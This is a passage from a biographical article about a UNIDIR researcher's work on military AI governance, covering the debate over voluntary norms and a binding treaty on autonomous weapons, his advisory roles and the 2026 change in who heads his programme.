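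Ioana Puscas, a researcher in the programme, later led its project on confidence-building measures for AI. Persi Paoli's role in that project is less clear than his role in the 2020 report, where he was first author. Puscas thanked him and Sarah Grand-Clément for advice on another UNIDIR paper, which suggests that he also advised researchers on work that did not carry his name.

Grand-Clément had already worked with Persi Paoli on RAND's Mediterranean forum. According to The Org's *Sarah Grand*, she was at RAND Europe from August 2015 to April 2021, finally as a senior analyst, and joined UNIDIR that May. She and Pauline Warnotte ran the French-language table-top exercise. UNIDIR's *Security and Technology* lists her in both the technology and conventional weapons programmes. Alice Spazian and Alisha Anand co-wrote the exercise report with Persi Paoli. Spazian was a graduate professional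 working on autonomous weapons, and Anand was a research assistant who had previously worked on export controls in India.

Others wrote some of the programme's main studies without him. Arthur Holland Michel, for example, wrote *Known Unknowns* (2021), about data problems in military autonomous systems. The exercise report cites it for the point that a weapon's data affect every stage from development to use.

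## Military AI governance and the change of programme head, 2024 to 2026

In 2020, Persi Paoli and his co-authors wrote about software that advises commanders. At the time, governments at the UN discussed military AI almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI as a whole. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution. They had also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Spain in February 2026.

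The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) gave governments background and points to consider as they wrote theirs. Yasmin Afina, a researcher in Persi Paoli's programme who works on international law and AI, wrote at least five works with him in 2024 and 2025.

Only 31 member states sent views, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The gap suggests that many governments did need help, though the briefing note evidently did not get most of them to reply.

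Persi Paoli's part in the REAIM summits' regional consultations was smaller. Afina alone wrote the two reports on the consultations, *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024) and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), and thanked him in both for guidance and review.

### Rules that armed forces already have

In May 2025, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) argued in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that armed forces already control their technology through contracts, doctrine, training and operating procedures, and should adapt these to AI. "Tactical" here refers to rules that lie between international law and what soldiers do on the ground, not to battlefield tactics.

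They gave three reasons for studying such rules. The state of world politics made new treaties difficult while AI was spreading quickly, existing law needed translating into instructions a crew could follow, and researchers had written far more about treaties than about these rules.

A navy might want software to help its frigates shoot down drones. A board of lawyers, ethicists and officers would first review the project. The call for tenders would then require bidders to test the software against deliberate deception and show how it distinguishes hostile drones from other aircraft. After the purchase, written procedures would specify what the crew should check before a mission, who may switch the software on and how to override it. Training would cover the mistakes of trusting the software blindly and ignoring it altogether.

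The rules of engagement normally let the software point out targets but require an operator to confirm each shot. If a swarm of drones arrives too fast for that, the rules could allow a more senior officer to let the software fire unsupervised, but only inside a fixed area and for ten minutes. The crew studies the software's log afterwards. If the navy later sells the system abroad, engineers have to retrain and recheck it, because it may retain patterns from the navy's operations.

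As their own example of the swarm shows, Persi Paoli and Afina wanted somebody with enough authority to decide beforehand when the software could fire alone and within what limits, rather than a person to approve every shot. This position is more permissive than that of the 2021 report on the table-top exercises, in which Persi Paoli and his co-authors had ruled out weapons that carry out every step of an attack unsupervised. The targets in the swarm example are drones and missiles rather than people, which narrows the difference.

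Persi Paoli and Afina acknowledged that internal rules are stronger in some countries than in others, and that states align them only where this brings a military advantage. They also expected some governments to keep their AI doctrine secret, and suggested that these governments publish an unclassified summary. An outsider would therefore have little way to check whether a navy followed its own rules.

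### Responsibility and the role of companies

Persi Paoli and Afina hold that commanders, operators and users are fully responsible for what the software does, even if it shoots down a rescue helicopter during those ten minutes, and that the state remains responsible under international law. Armed forces delegate authority from each level to the one below, under set procedures. An explicit rule on AI might be a useful clarification, the two wrote, but "the architecture to avoid an accountability gap is already in place".

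He was less confident in a longer paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), which he wrote with Afina, Grand-Clément, Puscas and two other colleagues. The paper sets out a road map for governments. Command structures assume human intent and control at every level, and he and his colleagues acknowledged that AI may make this chain of intent and control harder to follow.

The second view seems more realistic. The log would show which officer let the software fire, but that officer may have obeyed every rule and had good reason to trust the software. Criminal liability generally depends on what a person knew or intended, so a court might find nobody guilty, though the state could still owe compensation.

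The company that trained the software is a harder case, because public international law deals mainly with states and individuals. The road map described corporate liability as an open question and listed contract law, due diligence and human rights frameworks for business as possible routes. In the May note, Persi Paoli and Afina concentrated on what a ministry can do before anything goes wrong. It can make testing, transparency and certification conditions of the sale, even where no law requires them.

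This works best for a large buyer. A small country that buys a finished product may have to accept what the seller offers. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Arguello warns that states can import dependency along with the software, and offers five questions to ask before signing a contract.

Persi Paoli also wanted governments to draw on what companies know. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the UN's open calls for written views because companies and laboratories can answer them. But some technical experts never hear of the calls, and organisations in poorer countries often lack the staff to reply. Contributors also cannot tell how much their views influence the final report.

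In these papers, companies advise and governments set the conditions. That is a better balance than in the 2020 report on arms control, in which companies were expected to lead in writing the standards. Microsoft was still helping to fund the programme. UNIDIR later proposed a framework of responsible industry behaviour and launched it at the February 2026 summit, according to its annual report to the United Nations. The framework is the institute's proposal and is not evidence of Persi Paoli's own views.

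### Voluntary norms first

The road map has ten steps, one for the UN, two for regional organisations and seven for national governments. The UN step is the most ambitious. Governments would set up a regular process on military AI and begin with broad principles, borrowing language they had already accepted elsewhere, such as in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Later they would develop these into voluntary norms, perhaps as a code of conduct with technical documents on testing.

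The process would also produce confidence-building measures. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggested that states notify one another of certain exercises and deployments involving AI, to guard against the false alarms he had described in 2020. They also proposed a system for reporting accidents and near misses. Everyone could learn more from near-miss reports than from notifications, but armed forces would have to reveal their systems' weaknesses to possible enemies.

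The road map cites the UN's Programme of Action on small arms and its International Tracing Instrument as a model for combining a political text with technical instruments. Persi Paoli knew the weaknesses of that model from his 2009 survey, in which he could confirm marking laws in only a minority of states, even under the binding Firearms Protocol. Voluntary norms on AI might have a similarly uneven effect, but making them binding would not be enough, because governments also need the means to carry them out. The road map does include a training and assistance programme.

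The UN has since moved some way in this direction. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The Secretary-General had also recommended a dedicated process, so the road map was at most one influence on the decision.

### The case for a binding treaty

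Talks on autonomous weapons are much further along. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons worked on the elements of a possible agreement. Many governments favour two tiers of rules, which would ban weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war and restrict the rest.

In May 2025 the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross both called for a legally binding instrument. The case for one is partly moral, since many people object to leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm, and partly legal. Governments already agree that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they disagree on whether existing law requires human control. Austria and Pakistan argue that it implicitly does. The United States regards control and judgement as useful ways of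 complying with the law, not as requirements in themselves. A treaty could settle the question for the states that joined it.

Others, such as the governments that want the group to keep to technical discussion, reply that existing law is sufficient and needs only clarification. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention, up from the 42 that issued a joint statement in September 2025. But those 42 had left open whether the result should be legally binding, so the campaigners' total does not show how many states support a treaty.

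Another obstacle is the convention's consensus rule, which lets a single government block a decision. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 164 states supported a resolution in December 2025 that looked towards future negotiations. Six opposed it, including Israel, Russia and the United States, although the United States had voted for the previous year's version. Bruun and colleagues point out that supporters could also negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty.

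In his published response, Persi Paoli partly agreed with the campaigners. He and his road map co-authors wrote that voluntary norms would not prevent states from negotiating binding rules on particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons. They thought general norms might even help by letting specialists keep to their own subject. Their ten steps neither include nor advise against a treaty on autonomous weapons. In the May note, he and Afina said that treaties were difficult to negotiate at present, which is an argument about timing. All these texts give their writers' own views, which UNIDIR has not adopted.

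This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Any treaty would depend on the contracts, training and rules of engagement that he and Afina described, and governments can start on those now. But national rules create no obligation to other states. A government can loosen its rules of engagement in the middle of a war, when they matter most, and its enemies may never find out. A treaty would at least give other states grounds for complaint, although it would do little to restrain major powers that did not join.

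In March 2026 the experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin (2026) of Reuters that progress was urgent. The text under discussion was non-binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to his remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the work had reached "the threshold of consensus", and left the next mandate to the convention's Seventh Review Conference. That meeting is scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 (Reaching Critical Will, *Seventh CCW Review Conference*).

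### Advisory posts

UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics brings together governments, companies and researchers. Persi Paoli's clearest contribution to it is *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a report he published with Afina in May 2024. The report presents what participants said at the Roundtable's first meeting, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *A Landmark Forum for AI Governance in Security and Defence*. His role in running the Roundtable is less clear.

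The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) came out of the 2023 REAIM summit, which asked it for recommendations to governments and others. *Responsible By Design* (2025), the commission's main report, lists Persi Paoli and Afina as members of its expert advisory group, not as commissioners, so the commission's recommendations are not necessarily his. The two notes from May 2025 appeared in the commission's series of expert papers, which the British Foreign Office paid for. The experts chose their own topics.

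He also co-chaired a task force on AI and quantum technology for Think7, a network of research institutes that advises the G7 governments. His UNIDIR biography mentions the post but does not give dates or describe his work there.

### The Centre of Excellence

On 17 June 2026 UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. In an interview that UNIDIR (2026) published the same day, Persi Paoli and the institute's director, Robin Geiss, explained its purpose. Geiss spoke about dangers such as unintended escalation, and about the many separate forums that discuss AI with little contact with one another. He said the aim was better coordination, not a single framework for everything.

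Persi Paoli said that few AI initiatives dealt with peace and security, while much of the best practice in testing and risk management was developing outside the security field. He wanted the centre to connect that work with the security field. He said its early research would cover AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision), links between AI and other fields from cyber operations to biosecurity, and the spread of AI to new users. The centre would also work more with industry, help governments write national AI and defence strategies, and compile a lexicon of AI security terms.

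The lexicon is the most modest of these plans and perhaps one of the more useful, since negotiators have spent so long on definitions in the talks on autonomous weapons. In 2025 governments were still arguing over whether to keep the word "lethal" and whether "selecting" a target includes identifying it.

Much of the centre's work already existed. UNIDIR (2026) places the Roundtable, the proposed industry framework, an online portal of AI policies and the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics under the centre. The first conference, in 2025, drew more than 500 people to Geneva and another 6,000 online. Persi Paoli said that the centre would bring several years of work into one framework. Neither he nor Geiss gave a budget or staff numbers in the interview, so it is hard to judge how much the centre adds.

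### A new head for the programme

Two months later UNIDIR was looking for a new head for his programme. It had advertised the same post before, with a deadline of 21 June 2024. UNIDIR gave no reason in the earlier advertisement. He was head of the programme in May 2025, so that advertisement did not lead to a lasting change.

UNIDIR's *Our people* page still listed Persi Paoli as head on 15 August 2026. The institute published its new advertisement, *Head of Programme (Security and Technology Programme)* (2026), on 24 August, with a deadline of 20 September. By 29 August, UNIDIR's *Francesca Bosco* page listed her as deputy and acting head. She had been chief strategy officer at Protect.NGO before joining UNIDIR, and had earlier held senior posts at the World Economic Forum and the UN's crime and justice research institute.

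The two advertisements suggest that UNIDIR wanted a more senior and more political head in 2026 than in 2024. In 2024 it asked for seven years' experience of managing policy research and called a doctorate highly desirable. The head would carry out original research and report to the deputy director. In 2026 UNIDIR asked for ten years' experience, including five on technology and security at the international level, and did not mention a doctorate. It placed the post at P5, a senior grade for UN professional staff, and said the new head would formulate political strategy, advise senior officials and report to the director.

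Neither the 2026 advertisement nor Bosco's profile gives a reason for the vacancy or the date Persi Paoli left the post. It is unclear what position he now holds or whether UNIDIR has appointed a permanent successor.
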